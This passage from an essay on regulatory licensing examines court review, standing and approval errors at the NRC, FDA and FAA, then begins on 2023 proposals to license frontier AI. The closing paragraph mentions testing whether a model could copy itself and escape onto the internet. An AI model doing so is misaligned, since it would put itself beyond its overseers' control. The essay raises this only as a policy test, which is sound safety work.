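Bazelon soon applied his approach to nuclear waste. Federal law requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted Table S-3, which listed the resources used and pollution produced in fueling a typical reactor for a year. Licensing boards used its figures for every new plant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) explains that the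 table had no number for the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous waste, because the staff believed somebody would develop a way to isolate it. Under this "zero-release" assumption, licensing boards could never count a leak from the permanent storage site against a license.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in 1976 Bazelon's court threw out the part of the rule on waste because it found the Commission's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), holding that courts generally can't require more procedure than the statutes do. The justices left open whether the evidence supported the assumption. Since then, people who want to cross-examine an agency's experts have needed Congress or the agency itself to grant them that right.

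The NRC was by then revising the table. In the final version, from 1979, it admitted that water might enter an underground store, dissolve the waste and carry it out. But it predicted that a store in a bed of salt would hold, and kept the figure for releases after sealing at zero. It called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". To offset any optimism, it assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before the store was sealed. The appeals court struck down the rule again in 1982 because it prevented the uncertainty from affecting the decision on any particular plant.

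The Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to none. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose and was studying waste disposal separately. Second, the zero was only one figure in a table that was cautious overall. Third, the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". She also accepted that the NRC could settle the matter for all plants together, since they would all send their waste to a common store.

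The second reason is weaker than it looks because, although overestimating the gas and underestimating the leaks may balance in a total, the gas would reach people in the first few decades and a leak might reach people thousands of years later. Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes a much harsher description of the zero estimate, which says it means "no impact at all on the human race" for at least 250,000 years. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky accepted the table for individual licenses, but he thought the NRC should openly decide whether the waste problem allowed it to license any reactors, rather than hide its answer in a table of numbers.

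The United States still has no permanent store for this waste, and most of it remains at the plants. A court could hardly have predicted that in 1983. O'Connor wrote that the choice to rely on nuclear power belonged to legislatures, agencies and "ultimately, the populace as a whole", but her ruling let the NRC keep the question of waste storage out of each licensing decision, where the plant's neighbors could have raised it.

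### Who decides what a statute means

Courts now defer much less to agencies on the meaning of a statute than on scientific predictions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA's power to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it make power companies shift from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it. The NRC and the FDA can point to explicit licensing statutes, but an agency that began licensing AI models under a general consumer protection law probably could not show clear authorization.

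*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was permissible. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges then check that the agency stays within it and reasons sensibly. A lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that a general power to make rules is not enough to give an agency this discretion, but a power that includes some discretion can be.

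The reactor standard depends on "the opinion of the Commission", which grants discretion about as clearly as a statute can. *Loper Bright* therefore probably changes little about how courts review the NRC's judgment that a plant is safe enough. It matters more in disputes about whether the NRC may license something at all, such as a private storage site for spent fuel far from any reactor.

### Flavored e-cigarettes and the deference that remains

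Courts still defer to agencies on facts, as the example of flavored e-cigarettes shows. Under a 2009 law, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to weigh the benefit to smokers who might switch from cigarettes against the harm to young people who might start. It received applications for more than 6.5 million e-cigarette products, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026).

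Two companies that made dessert, candy and fruit flavors relied mainly on a review of the scientific literature in their applications. The review found too little evidence to say whether flavors help people quit smoking. The FDA refused the applications. It wanted a randomized trial, a study following the same people over time, or something comparably reliable to show that these flavors helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did.

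The companies complained that the FDA had changed the rules after they applied. The agency had said in earlier guidance that it would not insist on particular studies. In July 2021, an internal memo called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw". A second memo, in August, allowed other evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later, just before refusing these applications. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously found that the agency had not changed its position on the evidence it required, because its guidance had committed it to little. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change, gives good reasons and considers those who relied on the old policy. The justices also accepted the FDA's statement that the memos had played no part in its decisions, since the companies had not made a strong showing of bad faith.

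The companies did better on the FDA's handling of their plans for keeping their products away from children. The agency had urged them to submit these plans, then did not review them "for the sake of efficiency". SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had used the wrong test for whether this mistake was harmless.

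Judges can apply the same standard much more strictly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices blocked an air pollution plan for 23 states because the EPA had not properly answered comments about what would happen if some states dropped out. The four dissenters saw no evidence that the limits would have been different with fewer states. Hickman and colleagues describe both cases as examples of the rule against arbitrary decisions. An agency preparing a license can't easily predict how strictly a court will review its decision.

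### Who can sue

A refused applicant can almost always sue, because the refusal stops it from selling or building something, but people who fear harm from an approval often can't. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) explains the difference through standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a real or likely injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Standing is usually easy to establish for someone whom a regulation restricts, but "substantially more difficult" for someone who objects to how the government regulates others.

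The plaintiffs in that case, doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion, challenged FDA decisions of 2016 and 2021 that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but argued that they might have to treat women with complications. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough to let them sue, partly because federal law protects doctors who refuse to take part in abortions. It also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, saying that some issues may be left "to the political and democratic processes".

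A patient who takes a dangerous drug is more at risk than the doctors were, so she has a better claim to standing. But she would have to show that the approval is likely to injure her in the future, and if she knows enough to sue, she can usually stop taking the drug. After an injury, she can seek money from the manufacturer, but that doesn't change the FDA's decision.

People who live or work near a nuclear site face a different obstacle, because the NRC can refuse to let them join the licensing hearing. In 2021 the NRC licensed a company to store spent fuel in Andrews County, Texas. The company planned to store at least 5,000 metric tons and possibly 40,000. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, had asked to join the hearing. The NRC refused because Fasken had not shown a genuine dispute over an important fact or legal point, and an appeals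 court agreed. Fasken and a Texas state agency also sent comments on the draft environmental study.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that neither Fasken nor Texas could challenge the license in court because neither was a party to the licensing proceeding. The only parties are the applicant and those the NRC admits to the hearing, and commenting does not make someone a party. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two others, argued that both had participated actively enough to be entitled to judicial review. He would also have ruled the license illegal because he read a 1982 law as allowing interim storage only at reactors and federal sites. The majority didn't decide that question, though an appeals court had sided with the NRC on it in 2004.

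The majority had a fair answer to the complaint that Fasken and Texas were shut out. Texas never asked to join the hearing, and neither had told the NRC that the agency lacked the power to license such a site. Even so, under the decision, the NRC's rules on who may join a hearing largely determine who can later take the agency to court.

Courts are even less willing to review a failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff and money. Appeals courts have applied the same rule when the NRC refused requests to act against a licensed plant.

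People who can't sue the FDA can petition it. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* found that only about 12.7 percent of petitions from people and groups other than drug and device manufacturers succeeded. Most failed because the petitioners gave the FDA too little convincing evidence. Many of the petitions may have deserved to fail, but the people who bear a risk seldom have the means to run a clinical trial.

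### Does this tilt agencies toward approval?

Suppose an official thinks an application could reasonably go either way. If she refuses it, the company may sue and she may spend months helping to defend the decision, whereas probably nobody can sue if she approves it. Even a mild wish to avoid litigation would lead her to approve more borderline applications.

However, the e-cigarette refusals show that an agency can turn down many applicants despite this risk. In its first wave of decisions, the FDA refused 320 applicants who wanted to sell about 1.2 million products. Many of them went to court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*, but by January 2025 the agency had still authorized only tobacco and menthol flavors. Drug companies rarely sue over a refusal, partly because they will need the FDA's cooperation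 on their next product. Some people harmed by a refusal also lack an effective remedy, as the Abigail Alliance found when it tried to get experimental drugs for dying patients.

The tilt is more plausible for reactors, because the company is always a party to the case, while a neighbor has to be admitted as one. A good way to test this would be to look at a change in who can sue, with everything else the same. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let outsiders challenge licenses they considered wholly beyond the NRC's power, until the Supreme Court stopped this in 2025. If the threat of such suits made the NRC more careful, it should have treated borderline applications in those states more strictly than similar ones elsewhere, but there are probably too few applications to tell.

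### How often agencies win

Studies of how often agencies win in court do not isolate licensing decisions. The largest, *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026), used language models to analyze about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875. It found no consistent link between the official rule of deference and how often agencies won. Agencies did not clearly win more often after *Chevron* required judges to defer to them.

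Stiglitz suggests two explanations. Judges have too little time to work through most cases from scratch, so they tend to side with the agency whatever the rule is. In the few cases they care about, the rules are flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. He also acknowledges a third possibility, that agencies adjust their decisions to how strict the judges are. An agency facing strict judges might make only cautious decisions and win 70 percent of its cases. If the judges become lenient and the agency makes bolder decisions, it may still win 70 percent, even though the courts now allow much more.

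The early figures on *Loper Bright* are harder to interpret than either side suggests. Courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig 2025). *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) examined how judges used it in 91 decisions over about 14 months, and agencies won 57 percent of them, according to a summary in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), compares this with roughly 70 percent under *Chevron* and welcomes the drop as evidence that judges are correcting agencies that exceed their authority. But a Justice Department lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent" so far.

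With only 91 cases, chance could move the figure by about ten percentage points either way. The cases may also have been harder than usual for agencies, because judges had to apply *Loper Bright* to a disputed statute. To learn about licensing, researchers would have to count challenges to individual licenses and refusals separately, and record whether the applicant or an outsider had sued. They would also have to count the suits that judges dismissed because the plaintiff had no right to bring them, since an agency wins those without defending its reasons.

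### Whether review slows agencies or improves them

Critics say the threat of lawsuits makes agencies slow and defensive. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the federal auto safety agency largely gave up writing new safety standards after losing in court, and turned to recalls, which were easier to defend. In 1987, seven years after losing in court over its benzene limit, OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million again, so workers had waited for a rule that was no stricter. But Jason and Susan Yackee examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found little sign that procedures and court review had seriously slowed them.

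Delay also affects projects whose opponents lose. The Fifth Circuit canceled the Texas storage license in 2023, and the Supreme Court did not reverse that ruling until 2025. Most of the time before the Fifth Circuit's ruling went to the NRC's review of the plan, which took more than five years.

Defenders of court review reply that agencies prepare better decisions when they expect to explain them to a judge. The history of Table S-3 gives them some support. After the appeals court faulted the first version in 1976, the NRC acknowledged the uncertainty about waste. In 1978 it confirmed that people could raise health effects in individual licensing cases, and in 1979 it required boards to consider social, economic and cumulative effects too. Nine years of lawsuits made the NRC more candid and gave opponents more issues to raise, but they never changed the table's assumption of zero release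 from buried waste.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether the extra work improves decisions or only makes them easier to defend. Because federal appeals courts generally assign judges to cases at random, researchers could run a fairly clean test by comparing the later decisions of agencies that drew strict judges with those of agencies that drew lenient ones in similar cases. If the agencies that drew strict judges took longer and wrote more but made just as many mistakes, the critics would be right. If they later had to withdraw fewer dangerous products, without rejecting useful ones more often, the extra work would have improved their decisions. Stiglitz suggests studying the hiring of more law clerks in 1930 and the creation of new judgeships in 1978, because both gave courts more time to examine agencies' actions.

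## Whether licensing agencies approve too much or too little

A licensing agency can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval licenses a product that does more harm than good, and a false refusal rejects or delays one that would have done more good than harm. Counting the dangerous products that an agency later withdraws reveals only false approvals. The victims of a false approval can often identify the product that hurt them, and some sue. But if a man died of heart disease in 1971 because the FDA was still reviewing the drug that would have saved him, the statistics record only a death from heart disease, and his family probably never heard of the drug.

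Patients sometimes know that they are being denied a drug, as AIDS patients did in 1988, when they knew the names of the drugs they were waiting for. Harm from an approved drug can also go unnoticed, since a drug that slightly raises the risk of an ordinary heart attack can kill thousands of people without their doctors suspecting it. But for a long time politicians heard much more about harmful drugs that were approved than about useful drugs that were not. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug and had never tried to count the hearings that criticized approvals.

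### How the right threshold depends on the disease

Suppose companies submit 400 new drugs to the FDA, of which half work and half do nothing except cause side effects. The agency can judge the trials by either of two rules. The strict rule approves 2.5 percent of the useless drugs and 80 percent of the working ones, while the loose rule approves 20 percent of the useless drugs and 97.5 percent of the working ones. Each useless drug approved kills 100 people. If the disease is a deadly cancer, each working drug refused leads to 1,000 deaths. If it is a rash, each working drug refused leads to extra discomfort that is as bad, in total, as 10 deaths.

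| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 5 | 40 |
| Working drugs refused | 40 | 5 |
| Total harm if the disease is a deadly cancer | 40,500 deaths | 9,000 deaths |
| Total harm if the disease is a rash | Equal to 900 deaths | Equal to 4,050 deaths |

The strict rule does more than four times as much harm as the loose rule for the cancer, but less than a quarter as much for the rash. An agency that applies one threshold to both diseases will be too cautious about one or too lenient about the other.

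The answer also depends on how many of the drugs work. If only 40 of the 400 cancer drugs do, the strict rule leads to 8,900 deaths and the loose rule to 8,200, so the advantage of the loose rule almost disappears.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) made a more elaborate version of this calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. They found that the best figure was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual standard, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

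An earlier version of the analysis, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows how the method works. To score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, they added its yearly deaths to the years of healthy life lost to disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They scored the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 for every disease, the average for harm from medical treatment. They assumed a new drug has an even chance of working, and counted the harm to volunteers and the delay that a larger trial causes. They then looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

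| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

They also calculated which disease would justify the usual standard. A trial with a 2.5 percent threshold and a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug is best for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

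The calculation probably exaggerates the case for a loose threshold. It treats the harm of refusing a working drug as the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients, yet it also assumes that the drug's effect is small. If a working drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm of refusing it would be about 0.07 per patient, the same as the harm of approving a useless one. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's results, the best threshold is 4.5 percent for a type of viral pneumonia with a severity of 0.07 and a similar number of patients, so the threshold for pancreatic cancer would probably fall from 28 percent to near that.

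The finding that the FDA is too lenient about milder diseases is also doubtful. If the agency requires two successful trials, a useless drug has about a 0.06 percent chance of passing both. That is a far stricter standard than the 1.2 percent chance that the analysis recommends for prostate cancer.

A looser threshold would also change which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion. A company that expects its drug to fail won't run the trial for a 2.5 percent chance of approval, which is worth $25 million, but it might for a 25 percent chance, which is worth $250 million. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) estimates that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that reaches the final phase of trials, and warns that a loose policy could bring many of them back. It concludes that the FDA cannot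 loosen its threshold much without approving a large share of useless drugs. The danger is smaller for drugs that would earn little. If an approved drug would earn only $150 million, a 25 percent chance of approval is worth $37.5 million, which is less than the trial costs. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) therefore suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs.

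According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), FDA draft guidance lets a company and the agency agree, in specific contexts, on a trial that isn't designed around a fixed rate of false positives. They would still have to justify the design by showing how it performs in a wide range of scenarios. Someone must also decide how bad it is to approve an ineffective drug or reject an effective one, but publishing that judgment as a figure would at least let patients and legislators argue about it.

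### What the 1962 drug law cost

The best-known attempt to count false refusals is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which examined the 1962 amendments requiring proof that a drug works. Before the amendments, companies introduced about 41 drugs with new active ingredients each year, and afterwards they introduced about 16. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model of new drugs from 1948 to 1962, based mainly on how many prescriptions Americans had been buying. The model predicted that companies would have continued to introduce about 41 a year.

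Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs would have been worthless, as supporters of the law would expect. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped once doctors had some experience with them. But sales changed little between a drug's first and fourth years on the market, both before and after the law. He also used ratings by the American Medical Association. On a harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful use or cost more than an equally good alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70.

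Peltzman put the value of the lost drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year, after subtracting what patients paid for them. Weaker competition cost about $50 million more. Patients saved at most $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs, and probably less than half of that. He concluded that the law was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on medicines. These figures leave out the law's effects on drug safety, which he studied separately. According to Seidman, Peltzman concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor blocked any extraordinary treatment.

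One serious weakness of Peltzman's method is that his test for useless drugs assumes doctors find out what works within four years. Seidman points out that doctors generally can't learn this without large controlled experiments. Patients often recover anyway, and doctors credit the drug. By 1984, the FDA had judged that 1,051 of 3,443 products from before the 1962 law were ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out, but doctors had prescribed some of them for decades.

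Peltzman also attributed the whole decline in new drugs to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes: researchers may have used up the easy discoveries, thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful, and better science may have made safety testing more expensive. To separate these causes from the law's effect, they compared the United States with Britain, which had the same science and had also suffered from thalidomide, but regulated drugs much less strictly until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. They estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of an American drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. This is a large effect,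 though smaller than Peltzman's.

The pharmacologist William Wardell looked for specific drugs that Americans were missing by comparing the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States was far behind, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". According to Seidman, Wardell concluded that Britain had gained more from the earlier drugs than it had lost to their side effects. The FDA at first denied that Americans lacked any valuable drug. But it had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that one official who could block them thought there were already enough drugs on the market.

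At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman named practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs that some patients with asthma could tolerate better than the American alternative. In 1975, practolol's manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes and abdominal linings. The FDA's caution had protected Americans from these injuries, but it had also denied them oxprenolol.

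The lag has since largely disappeared. Carpenter said in WNYC's *The Life and Times of the FDA* that the agency's decisions have generally sped up over the last 50 years, and most drugs that both American and European regulators approved between 2001 and 2010 came out first in the United States. But *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) found a newer example of costly delay. In 2015, a copy of an off-patent drug typically waited 42 months for approval, although the law set a limit of 180 days. Doctors already knew what these drugs did, so the delay gave patients little protection from useless ones. With one generic competitor, the generic typically sold for 6 percent less than the brand, and with two the discount rose to 48 percent. Copies still need review because a factory can make a good drug badly, but that risk calls for a factory inspection and hardly justifies so long a wait.

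### Reactor reviews and the price of reactors

When an agency wrongly refuses to license a reactor, the people harmed include those who breathe smoke from the coal plant that runs instead. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. In an order of May 2025, President Trump blamed the NRC for the fact that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

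The NRC's reviews are long and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for design approval. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017 and completed the approval in January 2023. The agency charges applicants around $300 an hour for its reviews.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely refuses a license outright, but companies have not built most of the reactors it has recently approved. Since 2012 it has issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors, and companies have finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned two more in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and never started building the other ten, mostly because natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities in Utah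 and neighboring states, canceled their project in 2023 after its expected cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion.

The NRC's review of Vogtle took about four years. The expected cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $35 billion, mostly after the NRC granted the license. The builders had started before the design was complete, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Two European reactors of another new design, at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, also cost several times their original estimates, and the NRC had no part in either.

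The cost of a review is separate from the cost of the rules it enforces. Those rules require thicker walls, backup systems and detailed records for ordinary-looking parts, and Westinghouse had to redesign the building around the Vogtle reactors to meet an NRC rule on aircraft crashes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that expenses such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. Part of that increase came from poor management and part from safety rules that changed during construction. Faster reviews would therefore help small companies that can't afford to wait, but would do little to lower the price of a large plant.

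### When agencies lean toward the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. The 1962 drug law fits this theory only partly. Peltzman found no sign that drug companies as a group had profited from it, but Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

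The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a more obvious conflict of interest, because Congress had told it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1957, the AEC published an estimate that a reactor accident might kill 3,400 people at worst. In 1965, it updated the estimate for larger reactors, to as many as 45,000 deaths. It kept the update from the public until 1973, while it was licensing dozens of plants. The AEC had reasons to think such an accident was extremely unlikely, but the people who would bear the risk could not examine those reasons.

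The NRC still gave a company's finances too much weight after the two jobs were separated in 1974. In 2001 it was worried about cracks in the reactor lids of plants like Davis-Besse in Ohio, and its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned refueling stop in the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that wanting to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. The agency's chairman disputed this. According to the inspector general, staff had in effect demanded proof of danger before closing the plant, although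 the law requires the company to show that a plant is safe.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach, also stayed in use after a warning. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found at least four times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new label, so it negotiated with the company until April 2002 over how to describe the risk. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed more heart attacks and strokes than on a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

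In February 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market. The New York Times reported that ten members had ties to makers of Vioxx or similar drugs, and that nine of those ten voted for its return. The other members voted against it, 14 to 8. The ties may have influenced the votes, but companies may also hire experts who already think well of their drugs. Merck never brought Vioxx back. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies.

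Some critics blame such mistakes on the fees that drug companies pay, which now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than its source, which suggests that fees sped up reviews mainly by paying for more reviewers. This doesn't show that the reviews were as careful. Carpenter and colleagues argued that the deadlines that came with the fees made drugs less safe, but researchers still dispute this. The NRC also gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, yet those companies mostly complain that it is too strict. If anything, its hourly charges reward slow reviews. An agency's dependence on fees alone is therefore not enough to predict whether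 it will err more often by approving too much or too little.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, depended on Boeing for work as well as information. It had long let selected Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, partly because it lacked enough engineers of its own. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. After one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency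 reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that a charge of capture requires evidence that the industry itself pushed the agency away from the public interest. By that standard, the original certification was partly the result of fraud rather than capture, because officials can't favor a company by ignoring a danger they don't know about. The decision to keep the planes flying is better evidence that the FAA favored Boeing, because by then the agency knew about the danger and had quantified it.

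### Agencies that protect their reputations

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that the FDA's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, which also limits what it can do. He uses this to explain both caution and leniency. An agency that approves a harmful drug looks careless, and withdrawing the drug later means admitting the mistake, so officials have good reason to wait for more evidence. But waiting also becomes embarrassing when patients complain loudly enough.

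Carpenter (2004) models this mathematically in *Protection without Capture*. The longer the agency waits, the more it learns about a product, but the more political pressure it faces. It approves the first drug for a disease faster than later ones, even if the later ones are better, because patients with no treatment push hardest. This helps established companies, which are more often first. An observer could easily mistake the result for capture, although nobody in the model is trying to help the industry.

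The theory fits several of these cases. The FDA promised faster approval in October 1988, the same month as the AIDS protest. It approved 36 new drugs in 2004, the year Merck withdrew Vioxx, and about 20 a year over the next three, although companies may also have submitted fewer good candidates. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the planes for 20 months. But a theory that explains both strictness and leniency is hard to prove wrong. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the book's history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. Scholars also disagree about who sped up the FDA. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* calls those who credit patient groups, especially AIDS activists, "disease-politics theorists", and includes Carpenter among them. Drug companies also wanted faster approvals, so the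 timing of the changes doesn't show which group caused them.

A better test would be to compare changes that industry wanted but the public never noticed with changes that patients demanded but industry opposed. Capture would be the better explanation if the agency mostly made the first kind of change, and Carpenter's explanation would be better if it mostly made the second.

### Which way the mistakes run

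Licensing agencies have erred in both directions. The FDA was probably too cautious in the decade after 1962, at least about heart drugs. It has since become much quicker to approve drugs for serious diseases, and some of the cancer drugs it approved early still lack proof that they help patients. The NRC's rules and slow reviews are hardest on small companies with new designs, but the agency was too lenient with Davis-Besse, a plant that was already running. The FAA's worst recent mistake involved the 737 MAX, a new version of a plane it had first certified in 1967.

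In these cases, agencies demanded more proof from newcomers than from products already in use. This is partly reasonable, because experience with an old product is evidence about its safety. But shutting down a plant or grounding a fleet also imposes an immediate cost on a company that can complain, whereas refusing to license a new design may harm customers who don't yet exist. If this pattern holds generally, making every license harder to get would not fix the more dangerous leniency, which is toward products already in use. Giving agencies the power and staff to act quickly once a product is in use would be better.

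Researchers could fairly test an agency's standard by studying the products it barely approved or barely refused. Even if the average approved drug is excellent, the FDA may be approving too many or too few at the margin. Researchers could follow drugs that American reviewers refused and European reviewers approved, and the reverse, until later trials showed the drugs' effects. They would have to count the years of healthy life gained and lost, including those patients lost while waiting for approval. If the borderline approvals did more good than harm on average, the standard would be too strict. This test would still miss the drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive, which Peltzman was trying to count.

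Researchers need different tests for reactors and aircraft to judge whether an agency is too strict or too lenient. Plane crashes are frequent enough for researchers to compare new designs with old ones, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that researchers would have to use near misses such as Davis-Besse. They could also compare what each nuclear safety rule costs per death it is likely to prevent with what the government spends to prevent a death from air pollution. If the nuclear rule costs a hundred times more per death prevented, the NRC is probably too strict on that point, unless the public thinks a death from radiation is a hundred times worse.

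## Proposals in Congress to license frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Congress decided long ago that drugs and reactors need licenses, so people now argue mainly about how strict the agencies should be. It has not decided whether to require licenses for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are at or near the highest capability of their time. Members of Congress have proposed licensing them since 2023, but no such bill had become law by early December 2026. Legislators can therefore still write into the statute how much danger the public should accept, which Congress did not do for reactors in 1954.

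### The proposals of 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He suggested testing, for instance, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and having outside experts check that companies met safety standards. He did not say what level of capability should require a license, or how much risk the agency should tolerate.

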